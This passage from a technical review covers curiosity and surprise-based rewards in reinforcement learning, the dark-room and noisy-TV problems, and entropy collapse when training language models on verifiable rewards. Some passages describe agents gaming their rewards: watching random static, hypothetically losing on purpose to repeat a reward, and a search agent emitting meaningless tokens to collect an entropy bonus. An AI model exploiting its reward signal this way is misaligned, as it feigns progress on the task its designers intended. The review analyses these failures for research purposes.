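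Friston replies that surprise depends on the organism's model of the world, which includes expectations that evolution has built into its body and brain. The principle concerns average surprise under a model m, written H(s | m), which can be high in a dark room even though the entropy of the sensations alone, H(s), is low. Suppose an animal expects light 90% of the time and darkness 10% of the time. Its average surprise is 0.33 in a world that matches these expectations and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 in a room that is always dark, so it should leave the room. Cave-dwelling species have different expectations and stay in the dark.

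This reply works only if the animal's expectations persist. If the animal updated its estimate from what it saw, as a SMiRL agent does, darkness would soon become the least surprising thing it could see. Berseth and colleagues showed that a designer can supply expectations in advance. When they started the agent's estimate with pictures of Tetris boards that a user had chosen, the agent arranged its blocks to resemble a box or a checkerboard, without any reward specifically for making those patterns.

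Thornton makes a similar point with four imaginary camera robots at a football stadium. All of them minimise surprise and see a patch of pink. One expects images to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. Another expects texture, so it moves around until it finds a tartan flag. A third, which knows about football and elephants, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that evolution, or the robots' designer, would select the model with the lowest average surprise in that environment. The philosopher Andy Clark doubts that this identifies a single best model, since many species live successfully in the same woodland.

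### Does expecting to leave explain leaving?

In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) accept that built-in expectations can get an organism out of a dark room, but question whether they explain why it leaves. Hunger doesn't explain this, because an organism in an empty room could correctly predict that it will get hungrier and hungrier and then die. If it leaves because it predicts that it won't stay in dark rooms, any behaviour can be explained the same way, such as by saying that people dance because they predict that they won't stand still.

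Sun and Firestone compare this with a dispute between the psychologist B. F. Skinner and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Skinner explained behaviour by reinforcement and said that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Chomsky objected that if anything a person does can be put down to reinforcement, calling it reinforcing doesn't explain it.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) reply in *Controlled Optimism* that organisms make optimistic predictions, for example that their blood sugar will stay at a healthy level, and then act to make them come true. Learning and social influence can strengthen other predictions, so a hunger striker's political expectations may temporarily outweigh bodily ones. *Controlled Optimism* argues that the theory is testable because, once a researcher specifies an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations, the rest of its behaviour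 should follow from minimising long-term prediction error.

Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), respond by imagining a "Homeostatic Room" with a nutrient drip and a thermostat. It meets every bodily expectation, yet most people would want to leave. They argue that adding optimistic predictions about friends and hikes to the theory brings back the desires it was meant to replace. Pessimistic predictions are also a problem, because someone who expects to drink too much tonight may bring less cash to prevent it, whereas a mind that acts to fulfil its predictions should drink more. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) defends a version of the theory but rejects this use of "optimism", because an agent that wants to sit in the dark would also count as optimistic.

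The disagreement depends on whether researchers can establish an organism's expectations without inferring them from the behaviour they want to explain. They can do this for an artificial agent because its designer writes the expectations down, but it is much harder for a person, so Sun and Firestone's objection is stronger when applied to people.

### Rewarding information instead

In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) offer another explanation of why an agent that avoids surprise wouldn't stay in a dark room. An organism that wants to avoid surprise over a long period benefits from learning about the world now, even if this is surprising at first. They express this as minimising expected free energy, which includes a term that rewards information gain. Sun and Firestone object that the reply leaves the length of this period unspecified and doesn't explain why a terminally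 ill person would take an exciting trip that can't improve many future predictions.

Agents based on expected free energy belong to an approach called active inference. The information term may get such an agent out of the dark room, but the agent may still stop exploring too soon. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) show in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* that the information gained about an action's consequences falls like 1/n, where n is the number of trials. The likely error in the action's estimated value falls only like 1/√n, so the reward for information soon becomes too small to correct an unlucky estimate.

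Suppose an action is worth 0.60, but after 25 trials its estimated value is 0.50, while a familiar alternative is worth 0.55. A bonus of 1/25 raises the estimate to 0.54, so an agent that takes the highest-scoring action never tries the better one again. A bonus of 1/√25 raises the estimate to 0.70, so the agent keeps testing the action. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that the first kind of bonus, with a fixed weight, can lead to linear regret. They also prove that taking the square root of the information gain and scaling it suitably restores regret of order √T, provided the agent's description of its states loses nothing relevant.

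When the task is fixed, the corrected agent has no better guarantee than agents that use visit counts. It has an advantage over some value-based methods when someone chooses new goals after seeing the agent's data, because information gain doesn't depend on the current goal. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) also finds that if the weight on information is below a certain threshold, an agent may keep repeating short-sighted actions that don't reduce its uncertainty.

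Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, use information gain to replace the choice between two signs. They object that switching signs keeps changing what the agent is trying to learn. Hugessen and colleagues had partly addressed this by including the current sign in what the agent observes. The new method, PRIME, aims at a single reward:

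information gain − λ · irreducible uncertainty

The information gain is the expected surprise of the next state minus its irreducible part. If an agent knows that a coin is fair, the next toss has an expected surprise of 0.69, all of it irreducible. With λ = 0.5, watching the toss is worth −0.35. If the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, the expected surprise is also 0.69, but one toss reveals which coin it is, so none of the surprise is irreducible and watching is worth 0.69. The agent therefore explores while it can still learn and prefers predictable outcomes afterwards.

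In practice, PRIME estimates information gain from visit counts. Furutanpey and Dustdar tested it on the small versions of Butterflies and Maze, with 15 runs per method:

| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Highest success rate in Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| Reward for disagreement among predictive models | 1.72 | 100% |
| Random network distillation (RND), a novelty reward | 3.26 | 100% |
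| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Training on the task reward | 4.11 | 93% |

SMiRL again failed in the maze. RND succeeded in both environments, which shows that a novelty-seeking agent doesn't necessarily avoid catching butterflies. SMiRL's low score in Butterflies may be partly because training lasted 250,000 steps instead of 10 million. Furutanpey and Dustdar left a direct comparison with the adaptive agent for later work.

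Late in training, every agent without a task reward largely stopped reaching the maze's goal. PRIME's success rate fell to 4%, while the agent trained on the task reward kept succeeding in 14 of 15 runs. Once PRIME has learned how the maze works, it isn't rewarded for returning to the goal. Furutanpey and Dustdar therefore suggest saving the version of the agent from its most successful period and then training it on the actual task.

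### Predictability as an extra reward

A designer can also combine a task reward with a reward for avoiding surprise. Berseth and colleagues found that this helped a simulated humanoid learn to walk faster and fall less often. Falling is unfamiliar and bad for the task, so the two rewards mostly encouraged the same behavior. Starting the agent's estimate with eight recorded walks helped further.

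In *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), researchers added a SMiRL reward to make an artificial agent wait cautiously at an entrance, as real mice did, but the agent still didn't wait. They attributed this to the reward penalising surprise everywhere instead of only where caution was useful. The paper describes a penalty on unlikely states, but its reward formula, −log p, would favour them. If the researchers used the formula as printed, they rewarded surprise instead of penalising it.

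The dark room has also appeared in the training of language-model agents. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents received frequent extra rewards for prediction while learning tasks with few other rewards. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved at first, though never beyond the baseline. Their performance then collapsed, and none of the remedies the researchers tried restored it. A model with 1.7 billion parameters showed no early improvement. The collapse occurred with every fixed weight they tested for the extra reward. Only withdrawing this reward during the early improvement prevented it.

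## Agents rewarded for prediction error and the noisy television

The surprise-seeking agents of the previous section earn more in states they have rarely visited. A related reward depends on the agent's world model. At each step the model predicts the next observation, and the agent earns the squared error of that prediction:

r = ‖s′ − ŝ′‖²

Here s′ is the observation, ŝ′ is the prediction, and the double bars denote the distance between them. The agent goes where its model is wrong, which is often where new data would improve the model most. As the predictions improve, the reward falls and the agent moves on.

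This works as long as the model can learn to correct its errors. Suppose the error in a new room starts at 1 and halves with each visit. The total reward from that room then stays below 2, however often the agent returns. Now suppose another room has a television showing random static, where each pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best prediction for a pixel is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. After eight steps, a single pixel has yielded a reward of 2, and it keeps yielding 0.25 per step. The agent therefore earns the most in the long run by watching static, from which it learns nothing. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

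### Boredom and learning progress

Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) described both the reward and this flaw. He had earlier proposed the reward as a way to give an agent curiosity and a kind of boredom with situations that its model already predicts well.

Schmidhuber solved this by rewarding improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. A second network, the confidence module, estimates how reliable the world model's predictions are in each situation, and the agent earns reward when the estimated reliability rises. For static, the estimated error soon stops changing, so the reward disappears.

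Another version rewards the expected change in the model's prediction. If a model predicts a 0.5 chance of heads on a coin toss, heads may raise the prediction to 0.55 and tails may lower it to 0.45. The average change is zero, so the agent has no reason to keep tossing the coin.

Schmidhuber reported an experiment in a world with 100 states, whose reactions to the agent were partly random and partly predictable. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search. The experiment did not include an agent rewarded for prediction error, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewarding improvement rather than error.

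### Ignoring what the agent can't affect

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, knew of no practical way to measure learning progress, so they changed what the model predicts. In their example, an agent watches leaves move in a breeze. It can never predict every pixel, but the leaves don't matter to it. A useful model should cover only what the agent controls or what can affect it, such as another vehicle.

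Their intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) learns what to leave out. One network converts each image s into a list of numbers, φ(s), called features. It trains by guessing which action the agent took between two consecutive images. Moving leaves provide no clue about the action, so training gives the network no reason to represent them. Another network predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and the reward is

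r = (η/2) · ‖φ(s′) − φ̂(s′)‖²

where φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η sets the size of the reward.

In a version of the game Doom with nine rooms, agents earned a task reward only for finding a vest, about 350 steps from the farthest starting point. Agents with the curiosity reward needed far fewer interactions to find it. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on curiosity alone crossed a significant part of the first level.

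However, the agent may also control the source of the noise. If it can switch on the television with a remote control, static on the screen reveals which button it pressed. The features may therefore include the static, and the agent may again earn reward for failing to predict it.

### Predicting the output of a random network

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists several causes of prediction error, of which only one, too little data, is a good reason to explore. The error may also arise because the outcome is random, the model lacks the necessary information or capacity, or training fails to find the best available predictor.

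Their method, random network distillation (RND), replaces the question about the future with one that always has a fixed answer. A target network with random weights, which never change, converts each observation x into a list of numbers f(x). A second network learns to predict this output from the observations the agent collects, and the reward is

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where f̂(x) is the second network's prediction. The same observation always produces the same target. The error is usually small for observations similar to those in the training data and large for unfamiliar ones. Unlike a count of visits, it can therefore measure novelty even if no image ever appears twice.

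The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for an ideal player. Without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state, the best earlier methods found about half of the 24 rooms on the first level. The best RND agent often found 22 and occasionally completed the level. At the time, Burda and colleagues believed RND was the first method to beat the average human score without such help. Most of their experiments used 1.97 billion frames of play.

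Even without the game's own reward, RND agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. Their scores were less consistent, because collecting an object brings little exploration reward once it becomes familiar.

Burda and colleagues also counted future exploration rewards across games, but counted the game's own rewards only until the game ended. An agent that died trying to reach a new room therefore lost only the time needed to get back. If the game's rewards had also counted across games, an agent could have collected an early reward, lost on purpose and repeated this forever.

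RND makes the target predictable but doesn't remove randomness from the observations. A screen of 200 random black and white pixels has about 10⁶⁰ possible images, so the agent almost never sees the same one twice. If the network can't generalise from one random image to another, each new image still looks novel.

### Separating ignorance from noise

The simplest way to reward improvement is to compare the model's error on a transition before and after one training step:

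r = e_before − e_after

This can still reward noise. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for a coin toss, where heads is 1 and tails is 0, and moves a tenth of the way towards each result. After heads, the prediction is 0.55, so the error for that toss falls from 0.5 to 0.45. If the next toss is tails, the error falls from 0.55 to 0.495. The agent receives a reward of about 0.05 each time, although the model is no better at predicting the next toss.

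Learning progress monitoring, the method proposed in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoids testing the model on data it has just used for training. An additional network g estimates how large the previous model's error would usually be in the same situation. The reward is

r = g(o, a) − log MSE(o′, ô′)

where o is the current observation, a the action, and MSE the current model's mean squared error on the new observation o′. The network g estimates the logarithm of the error too. For a random pixel, the usual squared error is 0.25 both before and after training, so the reward is zero. If training halves the error from 0.10 to 0.05, the reward is ln 2 = 0.69. Halving a tiny error earns just as much, so the agent may spend time perfecting predictions that are already good enough.

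The paper shows that, under assumptions that include normally distributed noise, this reward is at least a constant times the information gain about the model's parameters. A reward near zero therefore means that the model has learned very little. The model may also have learned very little when the reward is large, because the inequality sets no upper limit on the reward for a given information gain.

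A different approach trains several models on the same data and rewards the agent where they disagree. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, compute the disagreement among K models as

u(s, a) = (1/(K − 1)) · Σ ‖f_k(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

where f_k is one model's prediction and f̄ is the average. If five models predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for a coin toss, the disagreement is 0.1. With enough data, they should all predict about 0.5, and the disagreement falls towards zero even though each toss remains unpredictable. This method has to train and run several models, and with little data they may disagree because each has fitted the noise differently.

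The agent can also estimate the noise and subtract it from the error. The aleatoric mapping agent (AMA) trains its model to predict each outcome and its variance. Its reward is the squared error minus λ times the predicted variance, where λ is a fixed weight. For a random pixel with λ = 1, this gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The agent may still prefer noise until its variance estimate becomes accurate.

### How learning progress monitoring performed

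An experiment with images of handwritten digits compared learning progress monitoring with AMA during this early period. A 0 was always followed by the same image, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The learning-progress reward fell to about zero in both cases after roughly 150 training steps. AMA's reward took about 400 steps to fall that far and was temporarily higher for the random images.

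In a three-dimensional maze, agents using learning progress monitoring visited an average of 1,348 of the 2,176 reachable states, 7.6% more than with the next-best method. The average covers one version of the maze without noise and two with noise. In the version without noise, agents using EDT, which rewards distance from states visited earlier in the episode, did slightly better than those using learning progress monitoring.

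Another test used a simulated car in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. The table shows the share of 100 regions of the state space that each method visited, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
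| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| EME, another reward based on distances between states | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error with ICM's features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

ICM's features barely protected the agent once it could produce the noise itself. Learning progress monitoring lost the least coverage, but its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain because its results varied widely between runs. Without noise, four other methods explored more than learning progress monitoring did.

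Learning progress monitoring also did best in four of six Atari games. When idle actions replaced the game's image with a random photograph, its score in Space Invaders fell by only 3.9%. EME had the highest score in that game without the photographs but scored nothing with them. In Montezuma's Revenge, learning progress monitoring reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while RND needed more than 40 million.

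### Curiosity-Critic

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) would ideally reward the agent after each training step for the total reduction in error across every transition it has seen so far. Computing this directly would mean testing the model on all of those transitions at every step.

Most of the calculation cancels out if future rewards count in full. Suppose the model's error on a transition is 5 when the agent visits it and later falls to 4, then 2, and finally 1. The improvements are 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which is simply 5 − 1. Each visit is therefore worth the error at that time minus the error left at the end of training. The final error is unknown, so a separate network, the critic, estimates it:

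r = e(s, a) − c(s, a)

Here e is the current error and c is the critic's estimate of the noise floor, the error that further training can't remove. The critic learns from the error that remains after each training step. Setting c to zero gives the original prediction-error reward, and setting c to the error after a single update gives the one-step improvement reward.

Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell shows a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell's pattern never changes, and neighbouring cells have related patterns. In the right half, the pattern is random on every visit, with a noise floor of √200 × 0.5 = 7.07. The agent starts on the random side of the boundary and moves one cell at a time. Its model predicts the pattern in its current cell.

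All methods used the same world model and took a random action in 30% of steps, apart from the agent that always moved at random. The table shows the average error on the 450 predictable cells after 35,000 steps, with the standard deviation over five runs. It also shows how much time the agents spent in the predictable half late in training.

| Reward | Final error | Time in predictable half |
|---|---|---|
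| Error above the true noise floor | 1.736 ± 0.063 | 95.3% |
| Curiosity-Critic with a neural network | 1.858 ± 0.080 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic with a table | 1.912 ± 0.070 | 32.0% |
| RND using the cell's position | 2.220 ± 0.109 | 52.8% |
| No reward, random moves | 2.348 ± 0.377 | 42.6% |
| One-step improvement | 2.939 ± 0.398 | 32.2% |
| Visit-count bonus | 5.588 ± 0.794 | 58.7% |
| RND using the pixels | 6.842 ± 0.212 | 1.3% |
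| Prediction error | 7.114 ± 0.147 | About 0% |

The agent rewarded for prediction error moved into the random half and stayed there, and its model ended up no better than an untrained one. RND failed in almost the same way when it used the pixels, because nearly every random pattern was new. When it used the cell's position instead, the static couldn't distract it, but its reward still didn't favor cells it could learn to predict.

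After 400 steps, the neural critic's estimate for random cells was within 5% of the true noise floor. Estimating how hard a pattern is to predict takes less data than learning the pattern, so the critic could guide exploration long before the world model was accurate. The model's error fell below 3 after 13,400 steps with the neural critic, 21,700 with RND using positions, and 34,400 with one-step improvement.

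The grid favours random movement, since it has no obstacles and the agent starts next to the predictable half. A random agent would probably do much worse in a maze. The comparison also leaves out disagreement and ICM, and the one-step reward is simpler than Schmidhuber's original design, which included a confidence module. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested their method in environments with complex images.

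### When new data overwrite old knowledge

A neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so training on new data can worsen predictions it had already learned. In the grid, cells in the same row share part of their input to the network, so training on static at one end of a row can disturb the predictions for fixed patterns at the other end.

A reward for improvement may encourage an agent to keep forgetting and relearning the same things. Suppose the agent studies room A until its error there falls from 5 to 1, earning a total reward of 4. It then moves to room B, where training raises its error on A back to 5. If it returns to A and relearns it, it earns another 4. The agent can keep collecting rewards by alternating between the rooms without its model ever getting better at both.

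Bhaskara and Wang's full objective would subtract the loss in A when it occurs. Their practical reward covers only the current transition, so it doesn't penalise the training that caused the forgetting. It can still draw the agent back to A, where the error is once again above the noise floor.

The grid results suggest that how the agent collects its data also matters. Late in training, the agent with the visit-count bonus spent more time in the predictable half than the random agent did, yet its final error was more than twice as large. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this error to the time the agent spent on static, but the random agent spent more time there during the same period. Each training step used only the current cell, so the order of visits may have affected how much the network forgot, though the experiment did not test this.

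### Curiosity and control in learned world models

In *Curiosity-Critic*, the agent's position identifies each cell exactly. An agent that learns from images must also learn how to describe its situation, and this description changes during training.

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, studied how this affects three rewards. The novelty reward favours rarely visited states, and the information-gain reward favours observations that change the agent's predictions. The third reward, empowerment, measures how much control the agent has over what happens next:

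E(s) = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

Here H(S′) is the entropy of the next state, H(S′ | A) is the entropy that remains once the action is known, and the maximum is over the probabilities of the actions. If three actions reliably lead to three different states, empowerment is ln 3 = 1.10. It is zero on ice so slippery that actions make no difference.

The first agent used a table of positions and directions in a grid with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. Over 10,000 steps and five runs, the information-gain agent discovered the most states, but it often slipped into the lava while trying to learn how the ice behaved. An agent can learn the slip probabilities, but only after many trials. The empowerment agent stayed at the start and never died. An agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment explored most of the grid and discovered more states per death than agents rewarded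 for either one alone.

The second agent was Dreamer, which learns a neural world model from images and trains its policy on the model's rollouts. The novelty reward worked poorly because Dreamer's descriptions of states kept changing slightly, so familiar scenes still counted as new. With it, the agent saw fewer distinct observations and used a narrower range of actions than with the other rewards.

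The information-gain reward had a different problem, which was that it measured what the agent learned about its current state rather than about how the world works. For Dreamer, Mantiuk and colleagues compared the model's prediction of the next state with its estimate after seeing the observation. If a model correctly gives heads a probability of 0.5, seeing the result makes it certain, so the reward is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on every toss, even when the model has nothing left to learn about the coin. In an environment with randomly moving walls, the agent kept following them and rarely reached the goal.

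Mantiuk and colleagues then placed the trained Dreamer agents in new layouts with only a task reward. Agents trained for novelty or information gain did better in predictable environments, while those trained for empowerment did better in random ones. Empowerment had kept the agent far from obstacles in predictable environments, but in random ones the agent had to keep moving to stay in control. Combining information gain with empowerment generally worked at least as well as either alone, but the benefit was smaller than for the agent that used a table.

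### Flawed models that choose their own data

An agent such as Dreamer uses its world model both to train its policy and to decide where to explore. Liu and colleagues describe how errors can then reinforce each other. A flawed model may lead the agent to places it already knows well or towards imagined situations that could never occur. The agent then collects poor data, so the model remains flawed, and training on its unrealistic rollouts makes the policy worse.

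Their solution measures disagreement among five small models. The agent earns a bonus for moderate disagreement, but it doesn't learn its policy from rollouts with too much. A state counts as risky if the disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the average for that step of a rollout. The agent discards a rollout if at least a quarter of its states are risky. The threshold changes from step to step because disagreement normally grows as a rollout gets longer, even when exploration is useful.

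In a driving simulator, their agent travelled an average of 502 metres after 100,000 training steps, compared with 391 for DreamerV3, which it builds on. Its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449, though it drove further. The bonus and the filter each improved performance alone and worked best together. Average scores on six robot-control tasks rose from 457 to 608. Liu and colleagues chose these tasks because DreamerV3 did much worse on them when learning from images than from direct measurements, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks.

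### What the rewards still miss

A difficult subject can look like noise if the model needs a lot of data before its predictions improve. Until then, the error stays high and learning progress stays near zero, so the agent may leave too early. Curiosity-Critic's estimated noise floor also includes errors that the agent's network cannot remove. Avoiding the situations that produce these errors saves effort, but a larger network might have learned something from them.

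Prediction-error rewards also don't distinguish useful knowledge from useless knowledge. An agent can get as much reward for learning wallpaper patterns as for learning how to open a door. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) study an agent that explores without any added exploration reward. It receives one goal state and moves towards states whose learned representations resemble the goal's. When it searches an area without finding the goal, training makes the representations of that area less similar to the goal's, so the agent searches elsewhere. Once it finds the goal, the representations of states along the successful path become more similar to the goal's, and the agent follows that path again. This method has no bonus to tune, but it directs the search towards a single goal rather than towards a good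 model of the whole environment.

*Enter the Void* (Sundar, Luo and Wang, 2025) uses a model's uncertainty to plan ahead. Its version of Dreamer simulates 256 possible paths and chooses between them using a weighted average of predicted reward and the entropy of the predicted states. Once trained, it finished randomly generated mazes 50% faster than ordinary Dreamer.

High entropy can still mislead. Suppose a door leads to position −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent knows both places well. A model limited to a single normal distribution predicts a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The door therefore looks uncertain even though the agent has nothing more to learn about it. Giving more weight to predicted reward can keep the agent from returning to the door, but the model still can't distinguish randomness from ignorance.

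The opposite error is harder to correct. If an action has a 1% chance of opening a hidden passage, the agent has about a 60% chance of never seeing the passage in 50 trials. If it never does, its model confidently predicts the ordinary outcome, and the predictions keep coming true. Prediction error, disagreement and learning progress can all be close to zero, so none of them gives the agent a reason to try again. Sundar and colleagues suggest that a language model might provide hints about such possibilities, but they did not test this.

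## Language models rewarded for correct answers

A language model can miss a good way of solving a problem when it learns only from its own answers, much as an agent that has never seen a hidden passage open has no reason to keep looking for it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program marks each of a group of the model's answers, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the model's code. Training then makes the tokens in accepted answers more likely and those in rejected answers less likely.

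The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model gets the same reward for a lucky guess as for a sound derivation, and no extra reward for using a new method instead of a familiar one.

### What a group of answers teaches

A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives each answer the advantage

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

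where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one of eight answers is right, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The right answer then has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. Groups with identical marks still teach the model nothing, so designers often drop those questions from the batch. This saves computation but doesn't help the model with problems it always gets wrong.

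Training can narrow the policy even when the rewards differ. Suppose a model chooses method A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. A and B always lead to the right answer and C never does. The average reward is 0.9, so if we don't divide by the standard deviation, the advantages are 0.1 for A and B and −0.9 for C.

The basic update changes each method's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, in proportion to the method's probability times its advantage. With a step size of 1, the changes are 0.06 for A, 0.03 for B and −0.09 for C. The probabilities become 0.614, 0.298 and 0.088, and the entropy falls from 0.898 to 0.874. B becomes slightly less likely, although it is always right, because A's logit rises more. Once the model rarely uses C, nearly all answers are right, so the updates become small and A keeps its larger lead.

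### Does accuracy cost entropy?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured this narrowing in 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families. They trained the models on mathematics and programming. Their experiments covered four algorithms (GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ and PRIME). At first, they took no steps to keep entropy up. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates.

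A simple curve fitted the results:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

Here R is accuracy on test questions, H is the policy's entropy, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, accuracy is 30% when entropy is 0.69 and 48% when it has fallen to 0.1. Reducing entropy to zero would add only two more percentage points, because accuracy can't exceed b − a, or 50%.

For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. GRPO, RLOO and PRIME all gave the same curve on one model. Cui and colleagues conclude that a model gains accuracy by using up entropy and stops improving when the entropy runs out. But they say the relationship may not be universal, since other researchers had seen different patterns with other models and training data.

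Entropy and performance both change during training, so a close fit between them doesn't show that a model has to lose entropy to improve. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* tested whether the loss is necessary by adding an entropy bonus whose weight rises while entropy is below its starting level and falls while entropy is above it. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, kept rising and overtook that of a model trained without the bonus.

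### The tokens that lower entropy

Cui and colleagues also derived how one update changes entropy. To a first approximation, in a given situation s,

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a|s), π(a|s) · A(s, a))

where π(a|s) is the probability of option a, A(s, a) is its advantage, η is the step size, and the covariance is taken over the options. For the three methods above, the covariance is 0.024, which matches the fall in entropy. If only C led to the right answer, every logit would change by the same amount in the opposite direction, and entropy would rise by about 0.024. Rewarding a likely success therefore lowers entropy, and rewarding a rare one raises it. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive and was larger on easy questions, where the model's favourite answers are usually right.

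The derivation treats every logit as independent, but a real network uses the same weights for many situations. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, tested a version that uses the actual changes in logits. That version correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints of their models.

A few tokens account for much of the effect. Cui and colleagues score each token in a batch by

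(log π − average log π) · (A − average A)

The score is high for likely tokens in successful answers and unlikely tokens in failed ones, because both updates shift probability toward tokens that were already likely. At the start of training, the average score was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65.

The first remedy, Clip-Cov, picks some of the high-scoring tokens at random, about 0.02% of the batch, and leaves them out of the update. The second, KL-Cov, keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the update but penalises the model for moving their probabilities far from what they were when it wrote the answers.

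Cui and colleagues compared these remedies with Clip-Higher, a method from the DAPO paper. GRPO normally removes the incentive to raise a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its previous value in one round of updates. This limit never affects a token with probability 0.9, because no probability can exceed 1, but it holds a token with probability 0.01 to about 0.012. Clip-Higher raises the limit to 1.28 times, so the probabilities of rare tokens from successful answers can rise faster.

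The table shows the scores of Qwen2.5 models after training, in percent. The averages cover seven benchmarks.

| Method | Average, 7B model | Average, 32B model | AIME 2024, 32B model | AIME 2025, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 16.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 22.3 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 22.7 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 30.8 |

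The published averages don't quite equal the plain means of the seven scores. By plain means, Clip-Cov is slightly ahead of KL-Cov on the smaller model (41.7 against 41.1), but both still beat GRPO. The published scores don't show how much results varied between repeated runs, so the small differences on the 7B model are uncertain.

Clip-Higher raised entropy and accuracy early on, but training then became unstable and accuracy declined. An ordinary entropy bonus did no better. It had little effect at a weight of 0.001 or less, and at 0.01 it made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy steady but didn't improve accuracy over the other settings. Cui and colleagues found no relationship between entropy and accuracy among the runs in which they controlled entropy, so a designer can't use the fitted curve to choose a target entropy.

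### One search agent, two failures

The entropy of the search agent in Verma's book both collapsed and exploded. The agent, a version of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, looks up documents over several turns before answering a question. Verma describes one run for each of five versions, so each entropy figure below comes from a single run.

In version 1, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. The agent's answers to the same question became more alike and so did their rewards, which left little difference in reward to learn from. The run didn't crash, but further training only reinforced the same behavior.

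Versions 2 and 3 added a fixed entropy bonus. Entropy still collapsed when the bonus was small, and the agent produced incoherent text when it was large, because the easiest way to earn the bonus is to spread probability over meaningless tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, choosing a token uniformly at random has an entropy of 11.5 nats, compared with 0.69 for a choice between two equally good continuations.

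Verma argues that no fixed weight can work, because the pressure on entropy changes during training. A weight that balances this pressure at step 50 may be too small at step 200 and too large at step 400. This doesn't hold as a general rule, since Cui and colleagues found a fixed weight that kept entropy steady, but the changing pressure explains why an adjustable weight can succeed where a fixed one fails. *EntroPIC* (2025) also makes adjustments during training, using proportional-integral control, which responds to both the current distance from a target and the distance accumulated over time.

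Version 4 used Clip-Higher instead of a bonus. Entropy fell more slowly and looked stable for a few hundred steps, but then collapsed as before. In *Revisiting Entropy*, however, Clip-Higher prevented collapse and even raised entropy, so its effect depends on the rest of the training setup. One factor is the number of updates per batch of answers. More updates made entropy fall faster under the usual limits and rise faster under Clip-Higher.

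Version 5 combined Clip-Higher with Clip-Cov. Entropy rose and fell in shrinking swings. Verma first described it as settling at 0.73, but by step 750 it was drifting down towards 0.64, still far above the 0.188 at which version 1 started. Because version 5 used both methods, the run doesn't show what Clip-Cov would have done alone.

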